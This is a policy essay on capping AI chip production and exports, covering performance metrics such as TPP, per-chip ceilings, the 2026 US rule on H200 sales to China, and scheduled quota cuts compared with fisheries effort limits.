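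Benchmarks measure useful work directly, including the effects of memory and links. SemiAnalysis runs one called AgentX, which replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing code. In a post on AgentX results, NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack did up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as an older H200 server with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3. A regulator who used the benchmark would have to choose a model, and the choice could change the exchange rate between the two chips fivefold.

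Benchmark scores can also change while the hardware stays the same. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lets participants in its agent benchmark use the same software optimisations that AI companies use in practice, such as reusing stored data from earlier requests. This makes the results realistic, but chips sold last year would need a new rating after each software update. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, fixed benchmarks soon become obsolete, and participants often submit software built specially for the test. They do this to score higher, but under a quota a manufacturer would want a low score and could easily get one by submitting slow software. A rating based on the number of circuits and the clock speed is harder to manipulate.

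Larsen and Dean need a unit for a different purpose, to measure the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. A company may own H100s, GB200s, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it has to convert hours on each into a common unit such as H100-equivalent hours. The company would publish its conversion ratios with each report, perhaps every two weeks.

Whether a company complies can depend on which ratio is used to compare chips. Suppose it uses 100,000 H100s for capabilities research and 100,000 Rubins to serve customers, all running around the clock. By 16-bit speed, a Rubin counts as four H100s, and capabilities research takes 20 percent of the total. By 8-bit speed, a Rubin counts as almost nine, and the share falls to 10 percent. If the limit were 15 percent, the company would comply only under the second ratio. The auditor would have to make sure the company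 did not choose whichever ratio suited it. A production quota has a similar weakness, but it needs only one official rating per chip, which the government can set before sales begin.

### How earlier US measures aged

TPP is at least the fourth formula that US officials have used to rate computers for export. In the 1980s they used the Processing Data Rate, which a 1988 report by NIST, the US standards agency, calls "essentially a bit processing rate". The report notes that the rate's definitions had changed over the previous 15 to 20 years and reviews a draft handbook on interpreting them.

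The next measure, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), lasted for more than a decade and was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers kept exceeding the limits. The threshold for national security controls on computers was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it rose to 2,000, and further increases followed. In 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), now the Bureau of Industry and Security, raised the limit under which microprocessors could use a licence exception from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS.

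Officials did not raise every limit. A related rule on shipments to countries that support terrorism kept a limit of 500 MTOPS, and the bureau later admitted that it had repeatedly overlooked it. Another control still began at 6 MTOPS in 2006, about the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985.

Changes in chip design eventually made the formula unusable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that CTP counted operations on short numbers. Cheap processors had become good at these operations to handle sound and video, so CTP overstated the processors' value for scientific computing by as much as a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply each instruction to a long row of numbers and mattered more for national security.

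Its replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies each processor's speed by a weight and adds up the results:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is the speed in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, which roughly reflects the share of peak speed that each type reached in real applications. APP therefore adjusts for this share, which TPP does not, but only with one fixed number for each broad class of machine.

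The bureau had also considered counting processors, and had considered adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the formula. It concluded that all the alternatives were too hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Critics of TPP now propose similar additions, which are easier today because AI chip makers publish these bandwidths. Officials would still have to decide how many operations a terabyte per second is worth.

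The 2006 threshold for computers was an APP of 0.75, which a machine without vector processors reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second. A single H100 can perform 67 trillion. Companies still calculate APP for general-purpose processors, as AMD (2026) does for its server chips, but it would be useless for AI chips. The B300 performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so its APP would be about 2 percent of the H100's. Officials excluded operations on shorter numbers in 2006 because they inflated the ratings of ordinary processors, but the 2022 rule for AI chips counts them again.

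A production cap meant to last for decades would probably still be in force after its first unit became outdated, and the 2006 rule shows one way to replace that unit. For several lower thresholds, officials looked for a processor whose rating matched the old limit, calculated that processor's rating under the new formula, and rounded up. A future agency could rate the A100 under a successor to TPP and use the result in place of 4,800.

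### When ordinary processors cross the threshold

The thresholds in 3A090 have stayed the same since 2023, and ordinary processors have begun to reach them. CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products, including central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server CPUs appeared to fall into the category with the faster procedure. Three Tachyum Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence for export to China. The bureau probably did not intend this, because its list of chip types covered by 3A090 leaves out CPUs.

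This is because CPU designers have been adding circuits for matrix multiplication. Normally, a CPU sends AI work to a separate chip, which takes time and requires more complicated software. A CPU with its own matrix circuits can run some trained models itself.

CSET calculates a CPU's TPP by multiplying the operations per core per clock cycle by the number of cores, the clock speed and the bit length. Suppose a CPU has 64 cores that each perform 2,048 eight-bit operations per cycle. At a base clock speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second, its TPP is about 2,000. If all its cores can run at 2.9 billion, its TPP is about 3,000, which exceeds the 2,400 threshold. The rule requires the theoretical maximum but does not specify which clock speed to use, and CSET recommends that the bureau clarify this. With 128 cores at the higher speed, the CPU would reach about 6,100 and need a licence regardless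 of its density.

A quota on total TPP would need a similar threshold, because regulators cannot count every processor. CPUs sell in large numbers, and ten million of the 64-core model would use up as much of the quota as 1.9 million H100s, although hardly anyone would train a large model on them. A phone chip that performs 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 320. A billion phones with that chip would have as much TPP as 20 million H100s, roughly the number of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Counting only chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 would exclude these phones for now, but if phone chips doubled in speed every two years, they would reach that threshold in less than five years.

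## Unit caps with a performance ceiling on each chip

A government can use TPP to repair a unit cap without replacing it. It keeps counting chips, but it also sets a ceiling, which is the highest TPP any counted chip may have, and bans everything above it. If the quota is Q chips and the ceiling is c, admitted compute has a limit that later designs cannot change:

C ≤ Q × c

Compute under the cap still grows while the average chip is below the ceiling. If the average starts at p₀ and rises by a fraction g each year, the growth stops after

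t = ln(c/p₀) / ln(1 + g)

years. Suppose a cap allows one million chips a year, producers fill it with B300s (60,000 TPP each), and officials set the ceiling at Rubin's 140,000. Compute can then rise 2.3-fold, which takes about 19 months at 70 percent a year. Without the ceiling it would rise 14-fold in five years and keep going.

Officials who want to guarantee a limit on total compute can divide that limit by the per-chip ceiling to get the unit cap. To admit no more than 60 billion TPP, the total for the first year's B300s, they would allow about 430,000 chips. But until producers switched to Rubin, that many B300s would provide only 43 percent of the intended compute. Setting the ceiling close to the performance of chips already on sale avoids most of this shortfall.

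The quota and the ceiling have to apply to the same object. If the quota counts packages and the ceiling limits each package, producers gain nothing by making packages more powerful than the ceiling allows. If the quota counted racks but the ceiling applied to packages, producers could put more packages in each rack. A ceiling without a quota doesn't limit total performance either, because buyers can link weaker chips. Matching one rack of 72 Rubins would take 480 chips of 21,000 TPP.

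### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

Since January 2026, US policy on chip sales to China has combined a performance ceiling on each chip with a limit on quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with a review of each licence application on its merits. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule's examples are Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100, and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the ceiling.

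Before export, a US-headquartered laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must confirm each chip's specifications. It may test a sample from each batch, but must do the testing on US territory. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them, and that the chips are not for military use.

The quantity limit is 50 percent of American sales, but the rule describes it in two ways. The introduction compares "aggregate shipments" of a product to China with total shipments to US customers, which sounds like a count of chips. The binding text limits performance instead. The aggregate TPP exported to China or Macau may be no more than half of the TPP shipped to American customers "for the same advanced computing commodities".

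The two versions set nearly the same limit in practice. The binding text identifies a product by its specifications, including TPP, so all the chips being compared have the same rating. A cap at half the total TPP of H200s sold in the United States therefore allows half as many H200s. The choice of unit would matter only if officials let an exporter pool products with different ratings, which the text is loose enough that an exporter could try to do.

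The limit is also cumulative. It covers all American sales from a product's launch to the date of the application, so it doesn't start again each year. The rule's summary restricts the policy to chips on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, but the amended regulations do not repeat that date, so a chip launched later could apparently qualify once American customers had bought some. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and therefore an allowance of zero.

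### How many chips the rule could allow

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that China could buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s. It starts from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million Hopper chips sold by the end of 2025, and assumes that 2 million were H200s and that 85 percent of those went to American customers. Half of those American sales is 850,000 chips, and AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 more. The total is about 14 billion TPP, more than twice what CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce in 2026.

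This estimate covers only the two chips subject to a 25 percent tariff when they pass through the United States for testing. If officials also licensed the H100 and the other AMD chips below the ceiling, CNAS's figure would rise to 2.3 million H200-equivalents. Each product has its own allowance, so the total depends on how many products fit under the ceiling and how many units of each were sold.

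CNAS expects the allowance to grow little from here, because American buyers moved on to faster chips in early 2025. The ceiling excludes those faster chips, and the 50 percent rule ties the allowance to products that few Americans still buy. Nvidia could raise the allowance by selling more H200s in the United States, since every two sold there would permit one more export.

McGuire's criticism of the rule applies mostly to its certifications. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), he calls the framework "strategically incoherent". If officials enforced it faithfully, he argues, it would block most or all sales, because high-bandwidth memory is so scarce that no exporter could credibly promise to leave American supply unaffected. If they enforced it loosely, it would not address the dangers that led to export controls. Commerce would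 also struggle to prove that a certification was knowingly false.

He also worries about the precedent. He calculates that a later rule applying the 50 percent formula to Nvidia's GB300 could permit 2.5 million of them. That is 2.5 times the million H200s he expects the present rule to allow, and 9.5 times their total TPP if each GB300 is counted as one B300. Much of the restraint therefore comes from the performance ceiling. Without it, the computing power allowed under a quota of half the American purchases would rise as American hardware improved.

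One reason for allowing the sales was that the H200 belongs to an older generation, and officials have described their policy as selling chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. Nvidia also argues that if Chinese companies keep using American chips, they will not give Huawei the revenue and developer community it needs to compete worldwide. According to the rule, its conditions are meant to stop China's advanced computing from exceeding that of the United States. CNAS, though critical, accepts that the American lead will widen if American compute keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed.

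### A limit of 75,000 chips per customer

*US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer* (Hawkins and King, Bloomberg, March 2026) described a further limit under discussion. Each Chinese company would be able to buy at most 75,000 H200s, with AMD's MI325 chips counting towards the same number. Officials had earlier set a limit of one million chips for all of China. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia privately that they wanted more than twice the proposed company limit.

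The plan was a pure unit cap, but with the January ceiling in place its compute had a definite limit:

75,000 × 21,000 = 1.575 billion TPP

This is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. How close a buyer came to it would depend on which chips it chose.

| If all 75,000 chips are | Total TPP, billions | H100-equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H200s | 1.19 | 75,000 |
| MI325Xs | 1.57 | 99,000 |
| At the ceiling | 1.58 | 99,500 |
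| B300s, with no ceiling | 4.5 | 284,000 |
| Rubins, with no ceiling | 10.5 | 663,000 |

With the ceiling, a buyer could get a third more compute by choosing AMD over Nvidia. Without it, the buyer could get almost nine times as much by waiting for Rubin. Hawkins and King estimate that 75,000 H200s need about 100 megawatts of power, enough for a mid-size data centre.

A limit per customer also needs a definition of a customer, since a large company can order through subsidiaries. Chips can also change hands after delivery. CNAS says Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. CNAS suggests requiring chips to report their location, which would help inspectors find diverted hardware but would not show who was using it over the internet.

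### What reached China

By November 2026, exporters had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the government had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The number approved is below the reported limit of one million. If every approved chip performed at the ceiling, the chips would total 18.5 billion TPP, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That total is close to CNAS's estimate, but this may be a coincidence because the committee's figure covers AI chips from Nvidia and AMD generally.

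Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 chips, the limit for each customer, while Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000. Officials may have counted a subsidiary as a separate customer or dropped the limit for Tencent. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. CNAS had warned in January that the rule was closer to a statement of policy than a hard constraint, because the administration could change it or approve exports above the limit at any time.

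Far fewer chips reached China than Washington approved. In July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then, the Chinese government was preparing its own quota. According to The Straits Times, companies would have to state how many chips they wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000 (*China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). In August, Moon reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 H200s each (*China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, 2026).

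AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, as saying in November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. About 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Kress gave no reason for the halt, and the article mentions no change to the January rule.

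The U.S. limits were never the main constraint, because China's own restrictions were tighter. The episode therefore provides little evidence of how producers behave when a performance ceiling and a quota both limit them. Earlier export rules provide better evidence, because Chinese buyers wanted as many of the permitted chips as they could get.

### Chips designed to fit under a limit

Chip designers can build products that fall just under a fixed ceiling. Nvidia built the A800 and H800 to fit under the 2022 limit on link speed, and the H20, with a TPP only 1.3 percent below the threshold, to fit under the 2023 rule. Each time, officials responded by limiting whatever the new chips did well. The first response took a year, and the second, the licence requirement of April 2025, took 18 months. Nvidia sold close to a million H20s in 2024. In the 2023 rule, officials tried to shorten this delay.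 According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the rule required exporters to notify the government about certain chips just below the threshold. Notification lets officials see a new design before it ships in large numbers, but they still have to decide how to respond.

Chips clustering near the performance ceiling don't weaken a cap on total compute if officials set the quota by assuming every chip is at the ceiling. Improvement in specifications that have no ceiling is harder to handle. Under the January 2026 rule, officials limit two specifications and only ask exporters to report the others.

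| Specification | Limit in the January 2026 rule | H200 | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | below 21,000 | about 15,800 | 33% |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | below 6,500 | 4,800 | 35% |
| Memory capacity, gigabytes | none | 141 | unlimited |
| Link speed to other chips, gigabytes per second | none | 900 | unlimited |
| Peak power, watts | none | 700 | unlimited |

A future chip could therefore comply with the ceiling and still be much more useful than an H200. It could hold a larger model in memory, exchange data with more chips at once, and use less electricity. Faster links would matter most for training, where thousands of chips have to share results. Under the January rule, sellers would earn an export allowance for such a chip only by selling it to American buyers, few of whom would want one so far behind Rubin. A worldwide cap would lack this safeguard, because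 every buyer would be limited to chips below the ceiling.

Designers could also improve the slower number formats. TPP counts only the format in which a chip scores highest, so a ceiling of 21,000 lets the same chip perform 1,312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 2,625 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A chip like Rubin, whose 16-bit score is less than half its 8-bit score, would leave part of that allowance unused. Under a ceiling, Nvidia would have a reason to bring every format up to the limit. The total TPP under the cap would not change, but developers who work in 16-bit formats would get more compute from the same number of chips.

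Separate ceilings for memory capacity, links and each number format would close these gaps. But each added limit would also rule out some chips that pose no particular danger, and officials would have to revise more numbers as designs changed.

A low ceiling also wastes resources. Replacing one Rubin with chips of 21,000 TPP takes almost seven packages, each with its own memory, wiring and place on a board. As factories improve, the compute die for such a chip shrinks but the surrounding equipment is still needed, so a larger share of the buyer's money goes to equipment that does no arithmetic. Ordinary processors would eventually reach the ceiling too. A server CPU with a TPP of 6,100, like the larger example in the previous section, would exceed 21,000 in under four years if its speed doubled every two years. Governments would then have to exempt such processors, stop their development,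 or raise the ceiling and cut the quota to match.

### A ceiling that moves

In August 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under it, American companies could sell chips to China only if they were at most marginally better than the best chip China could make in commercially relevant quantities. Officials would compare chips on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth, using a yearly assessment by the intelligence agencies. A second limit would hold China's total compute, including compute from chips it made itself, to 10 percent of the American total.

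Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, make a similar proposal, but would allow only chips that match China's own. They estimate that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. The difference in processing power implies a TPP of about 12,000 for the 910C. With a ceiling at that level, 75,000 chips would provide at most 57,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000, and Nvidia could not sell the H200 in China.

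What a ceiling does over time depends on its reference point.

| Ceiling set at | When American chips improve | When Chinese chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | Stays the same | Stays the same, and stops mattering once Chinese chips are better |
| 18 months behind the best American chip | Rises at the same rate | Stays the same |
| China's best mass-produced chip | Stays the same | Rises at the same rate |

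Setting the ceiling a fixed time behind the best American chips lowers it but does not slow its growth. If those chips gain 70 percent a year in TPP, a chip 18 months behind always has about 45 percent of their performance, and a fixed number of chips at the ceiling provides 70 percent more compute each year. Moolenaar objects to this approach because it lets American progress set the pace of Chinese AI. His own reference point would make the ceiling rise more slowly, at least for now, since Phillips-Robins and Tan report that Huawei expects its chips to improve more slowly than Nvidia's.

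A worldwide cap covers every producer, so there are no outside producers whose chips could serve as a reference for the performance ceiling. The ceiling could be a fixed number or rise with the most advanced chips, but if it rose, the cap would again loosen as hardware improves.

Moolenaar's 10 percent limit works differently from his ceiling. If U is the American total and D is China's total before any new imports, the largest permitted import is

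M = 0.1 × U − D

Better or more numerous Chinese chips raise D, which reduces the room for imports, while the rolling ceiling would let in stronger American chips. The two limits partly offset each other. American growth raises U, which increases the room for imports.

This makes the ratio a poor way to hold China's compute steady. Suppose the United States has three-quarters of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or 15 million. China's limit is then 1.5 million. If American compute triples in a year, as CNAS says it has historically, the limit rises to 4.5 million. If China started at its limit and made another 390,000 H100-equivalents at home, CNAS's estimate for 2026, it could import 2.6 million more, which exceeds the 2.3 million in CNAS's highest estimate for the January rule. The ratio preserves an American lead, as Moolenaar wants, but it would hold China's total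 steady only if the American total also stayed steady.

The calculation is also very sensitive to errors. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the present American advantage between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. If the United States has the same 15 million H100-equivalents, China would have between 1.25 million and 1.67 million. It could import 250,000 at the lower figure but none at the higher one, which would already be over the limit. Estimates of Chinese production differ even more. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

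Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that intelligence agencies are well suited to this kind of commercial estimate. With yearly updates, one mistake would affect a year of orders, and the chips would stay in use long after officials corrected it. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the problem is manageable if governments decide in advance which error would be worse and choose the ratio accordingly. They suggest 8 or 9 to 1, which would permit more sales than Moolenaar's 10 to 1. McGuire would instead deny all AI chip exports to China, which would remove the need for a ceiling or a ratio.

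Moolenaar's total also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, but he separately proposed applying the same performance threshold to cloud access. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule aimed at such rentals. The rule requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, and makes it harder for data centres anywhere to give Chinese companies remote access.

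Priority for American buyers has advanced further than the letter's other ideas. McGuire traces the January rule's supply certifications to the GAIN AI Act, and Hawkins and King note that legislation with the same aim failed in 2025 after Nvidia opposed it. The January rule has a fixed ceiling instead of the letter's rolling threshold. It also has a 50 percent limit instead of the 10 percent ratio, and that limit compares sales of one product at a time, regardless of how much compute either country already has.

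## Tightening the quota on a fixed schedule

A government can also let chips improve freely and cut the number it allows each year. Under a fixed schedule, officials forecast how fast chips will improve and write a matching series of cuts into the rules before the cap begins. If they forecast growth of f a year, the quota t years after the start is

Q(t) = Q₀ / (1 + f)^t

which means a yearly cut of f/(1 + f). A forecast of 36 percent, the lowest of the growth rates estimated earlier for the average chip, calls for a cut of about 26.5 percent a year. A forecast of 80 percent, the highest, calls for about 44 percent. After five years, a quota of one million chips would fall to about 215,000 at the lower rate and 53,000 at the higher one.

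If chips actually improve by g a year, the admitted compute is

C(t) = C₀ × ((1 + g)/(1 + f))^t

so it stays constant only if the forecast is right. The table shows admitted compute after five years as a percentage of the starting level.

| Actual growth per year | Cuts of 26.5% (forecast 36%) | Cuts of 37.5% (forecast 60%) | Cuts of 44.4% (forecast 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 43% | 19% | 11% |
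| 36% | 100% | 44% | 25% |
| 60% | 225% | 100% | 55% |
| 80% | 406% | 180% | 100% |

Small forecasting errors do little harm. If officials forecast that chips will improve by 50 percent a year and they improve by 55 percent, the total compute allowed under the quota rises by 18 percent in five years. But a forecast that is exactly right for one measure of performance can be far off for another. If 16-bit performance and TPP kept growing as they did from the A100 to Rubin, cuts that held total 16-bit compute steady would let total TPP almost double in five years.

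An error in forecasting chip performance affects the total compute in use more slowly than it affects yearly output. If quota cuts are set to offset 36 percent annual growth in performance per chip but actual growth is 80 percent, the first five years of production would total 9.5 times the first year's compute instead of the intended 5 times. If chips last five years, the total compute in use by then would be about 1.9 times as large as planned.

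### Growth in jumps

Chip performance rises only when a new generation replaces an old one, but the quota falls every year. Suppose performance jumps by 85 percent every two years, which averages 36 percent a year, and officials cut the quota by 26.5 percent a year. Their forecast of average growth is exactly right, but the total compute the quota allows still rises and falls. In the table, 100 is the first year's level.

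| Year | Quota | Compute if new chips arrive in years 2 and 4 | Compute if new chips arrive in years 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 74 | 136 | 74 |
| 3 | 54 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 136 | 74 |
| 5 | 29 | 100 | 100 |

If the schedule starts just before a chip launch, compute is 36 percent above the target in each launch year. If it starts just after one, compute never exceeds the target but is 26 percent below it in the years between launches.

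A schedule that started now would begin just before a large jump in chip performance. If B300s filled a quota of one million chips this year and Rubins filled next year's quota of 735,000, total TPP would rise by 72 percent and total 8-bit compute would grow more than 2.5-fold. Even if the cuts were set to offset 70 percent annual growth in performance per chip, total TPP would rise by 37 percent. Keeping it constant would require cutting the quota by 57 percent in a single year.

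Officials could instead make one large cut every two years, timed for the next generation of chips. But producers choose their launch dates and often change them. In the example above, the cut would be 46 percent. If the new chips came a year before the cut, compute would be 85 percent too high for that year, and if they came a year after, it would be 46 percent too low for that year.

### Limits on boats and fishing days

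No government has tried such a schedule on AI chips, but fisheries regulators have decades of experience with limits on equipment that keeps improving. Many restrict the number of boats, their engine power or their days at sea instead of the catch. These limits loosen over time, as a unit cap does, because a boat catches more per day once its owner fits better nets, sonar or satellite navigation. Fisheries scientists call this technological creep.

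Palomares and Pauly reviewed more than 50 studies in 2019 and found creep of about 2 percent a year, according to their employer, the University of British Columbia. Another review, *Technological development in fisheries management*, estimates 3.2 percent. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* gives an average of 3.5 percent, with 1.4 percent for industrial fleets and 5 percent for small-scale ones.

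Chips improve at least ten times as fast as fishing boats. At 2 percent a year, a boat's fishing power doubles in 35 years, while a chip's performance doubles in little more than two years even at the lowest growth rate for chips. If a fisheries regulator ignored creep of 3.2 percent a year for a decade, real fishing effort would rise by 37 percent. A unit cap on chips loosens that much in about a year at the lowest chip growth rate.

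A bad forecast also does much less harm in a fishery than it would with chips. *A Retrospective Evaluation of Sustainable Yields for Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery* (Wang and Wang, 2012) assumes creep of 2.5 percent in most years but 5 percent from 1988 to 1992, when boats acquired satellite navigation and plotters. Yearly cuts set for 2.5 percent would have let real effort rise by 13 percent in those five years. If yearly cuts to a chip quota were set for 36 percent improvement and chips improved at twice that rate, compute would more than triple in five years.

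Even slow efficiency gains can undermine a rule that ignores them. *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries* (Eigaard, 2010) includes a European Commission chart of the total engine power of European fleets since 1992. Policies to shrink the fleets reduced engine power, but if boats became 3 percent more efficient each year, the fleets' real fishing capacity kept growing.

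Eigaard also notes that the boats that leave a fleet under such policies are often the oldest and least efficient. Chip producers could likewise meet a shrinking quota by dropping their weakest chips. In 2024, Nvidia could have achieved almost all of a 26.5 percent cut by no longer selling the H20, its weakened chip for China, which would have removed little compute. Basing the first quota on the strongest chip on sale would prevent this.

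### Yearly votes in the Faroe Islands

Since 1996, the Faroe Islands, a self-governing territory of Denmark in the North Atlantic, have limited fishing days for boats that catch cod, haddock and saithe. Løkkegaard, Andersen and colleagues evaluated the system for the Danish government in *Report on the Faroese Fisheries Regulation* (2007). They found that days at sea are easier to check than catches, especially by satellite, and that crews have less reason to throw fish away or misreport what they caught. But owners have a reason to catch more per day, so the number of days has to keep falling. The system's planners had anticipated this, but the government did not adjust the allocations for it.

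Parliament sets the number of fishing days each year, after hearing from marine scientists and a committee of industry representatives. Danielsen (2020) reports in *Fishing for Sustainability* that the first allocation exceeded scientific advice by 69 percent, and that fishing pressure on cod stayed above the official target every year from 1996 to 2016. She attributes the failure partly to the industry's political influence and partly to politicians who put jobs ahead of fish stocks.

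Parliament did make some cuts. Fiskivinnu- og samferðslumálaráðið's *Broad support for reduction of effort in Faroese fisheries* (2007), a notice from the fisheries ministry, reports a unanimous vote to reduce fishing days by 2 percent. That would roughly offset one year of creep at the rate Palomares and Pauly found, but it would not make up for an allocation that was too high from the start. Løkkegaard and colleagues had estimated that fishing effort needed to fall by 25 to 30 percent to meet the limits international scientists recommended.

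The effect varied by type of boat. Eigaard reports that pair trawlers, which work in twos to pull a single net, increased their saithe catch per day by 50 percent after the switch from catch quotas to fishing days. Their owners had replaced old boats with modern ones of the same official capacity. Boats that fish with long lines of baited hooks changed much less. *Fishing power increases from technological development in the Faroe Islands longline fishery* (2011) found that the number of hooks they fished per day grew by only 0.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2002, compared with 1.5 percent under the earlier catch limits.

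A limit on days therefore does not always speed up creep. One likely reason for the difference is that the limit was tighter for some boats than for others. Danielsen calculates that pair trawlers used 90 percent of their allotted days on average between 1996 and 2015, while coastal longliners used only 53 percent. Owners with unused days can catch more by going out more often, so they have little need for better boats. Chip producers would be in the same position in the early years of a generous quota, but yearly cuts of 26 to 44 percent would soon make the quota binding.

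### Deep cuts in Australia's prawn fishery

Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery has limited boats and gear for decades. *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series* (Parker, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fishing power has risen sixfold since 1970, or about 3.6 percent a year. The estimate compares actual catches with those a hypothetical standard boat would have made. At 36 percent a year, chips would improve sixfold in less than six years.

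The regulator has also changed the unit it limits. It first counted hull size and engine power, then switched in 2000 to the length of the headrope, which runs along the top of a net's mouth. Since 2008 much of the fleet has moved from towing two nets to four, and Parker and colleagues estimate that a boat with four nets sweeps 1.56 times as much seabed.

Dichmont (2006), in *Management strategies for an input-controlled fishery*, found that efficiency gains had fully offset earlier cuts in fishing effort. Tiger prawns, one of the most valuable catches, did not recover until a major round of cuts in 2001. According to Wang and Wang, boats spent 12,736 days fishing for tiger prawns in 2000 and 4,889 in 2009, a fall of about 10 percent a year. Even if boats became 2.5 percent more efficient each year, real effort fell by about half. Scientists judged both main tiger prawn species overfished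 in 2002, and the stocks rebounded within a few years.

Wang and Wang argue that the later cuts went too far. They estimate that if the fleet had stayed at its 2005 size of 89 boats instead of shrinking to 52, it would have caught 40 percent more tiger prawns between 2006 and 2009 and earned an extra A$17 million. The government aimed for the highest profit rather than the largest sustainable catch, so part of the disagreement is about goals. The recovery shows that cuts much larger than creep can work. It does not show whether a fixed schedule would work, because officials decided each cut separately and used surveys of the boats' equipment to estimate how fishing power was changing.

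### Arguments for fixing the cuts in advance

Predictability is useful to an industry that plans its factories years ahead. Under yearly cuts of 26.5 percent, a company planning a plant that will open in four years knows that the world quota will then be 29 percent of its present level, so it can build a smaller plant or none. If governments decided the quota each year, the company might build a plant sized for a larger quota and then lobby for it.

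A fixed schedule also removes the yearly vote on the quota. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight publications on international AI agreements, finds chip production caps in only two: MIRI's draft treaty, with its fallback ban on new chips, and the Pause Button proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The latter would let governments adjust national quotas in response to risk assessments, demand, geopolitical stability or stockpiles of hardware. Governments could use any of these as a reason to postpone a cut. With chips improving by 36 percent a year, skipping one cut would permanently raise compute by 36 percent unless governments made up for it later.

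Jacobsen, a former skipper and critic of scientific advice, has proposed in *Fishing News* a schedule for cutting fishing days in the Faroe Islands. He thinks a correct number of days could stay fixed forever if boats did not improve. Because boats do improve, he suggests an automatic legal cut of up to 1.5 percent a year, which would also stop scientists from claiming that a larger cut is needed.

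Inspection is simple because officials only count chips and compare the total with that year's quota. They still need a definition of an AI chip, but they don't have to calculate how much faster this year's chips are. Governments can also set a wafer quota that shrinks on a schedule. If compute per wafer grows by 35 to 53 percent a year, as it did from the A100 to Rubin, the quota would have to fall by 26 to 35 percent a year to offset the growth.

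### Arguments against

A fixed schedule writes a forecast of chip performance into law, and such forecasts have been poor even over a single generation. Dean's forecast for Rubin, for example, was well above the chip's actual 16-bit performance and well below its TPP. A ten-year schedule would cover about five generations. If the cuts assumed growth of 36 percent a year and performance actually grew 80 percent a year, compute would be 16 times the intended level by the end.

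The choice of rate is also open to lobbying. Jacobsen's maximum of 1.5 percent is less than half the 3.2 percent average from the review of fishing technology. If boats improved by 3.2 percent a year, real fishing effort would still grow by 39 percent in 20 years under his schedule. Chip producers would also have reason to argue for a low forecast, and could point to the 36 percent trend across all chip designs. Once governments had agreed on a forecast, they might not revisit it for years.

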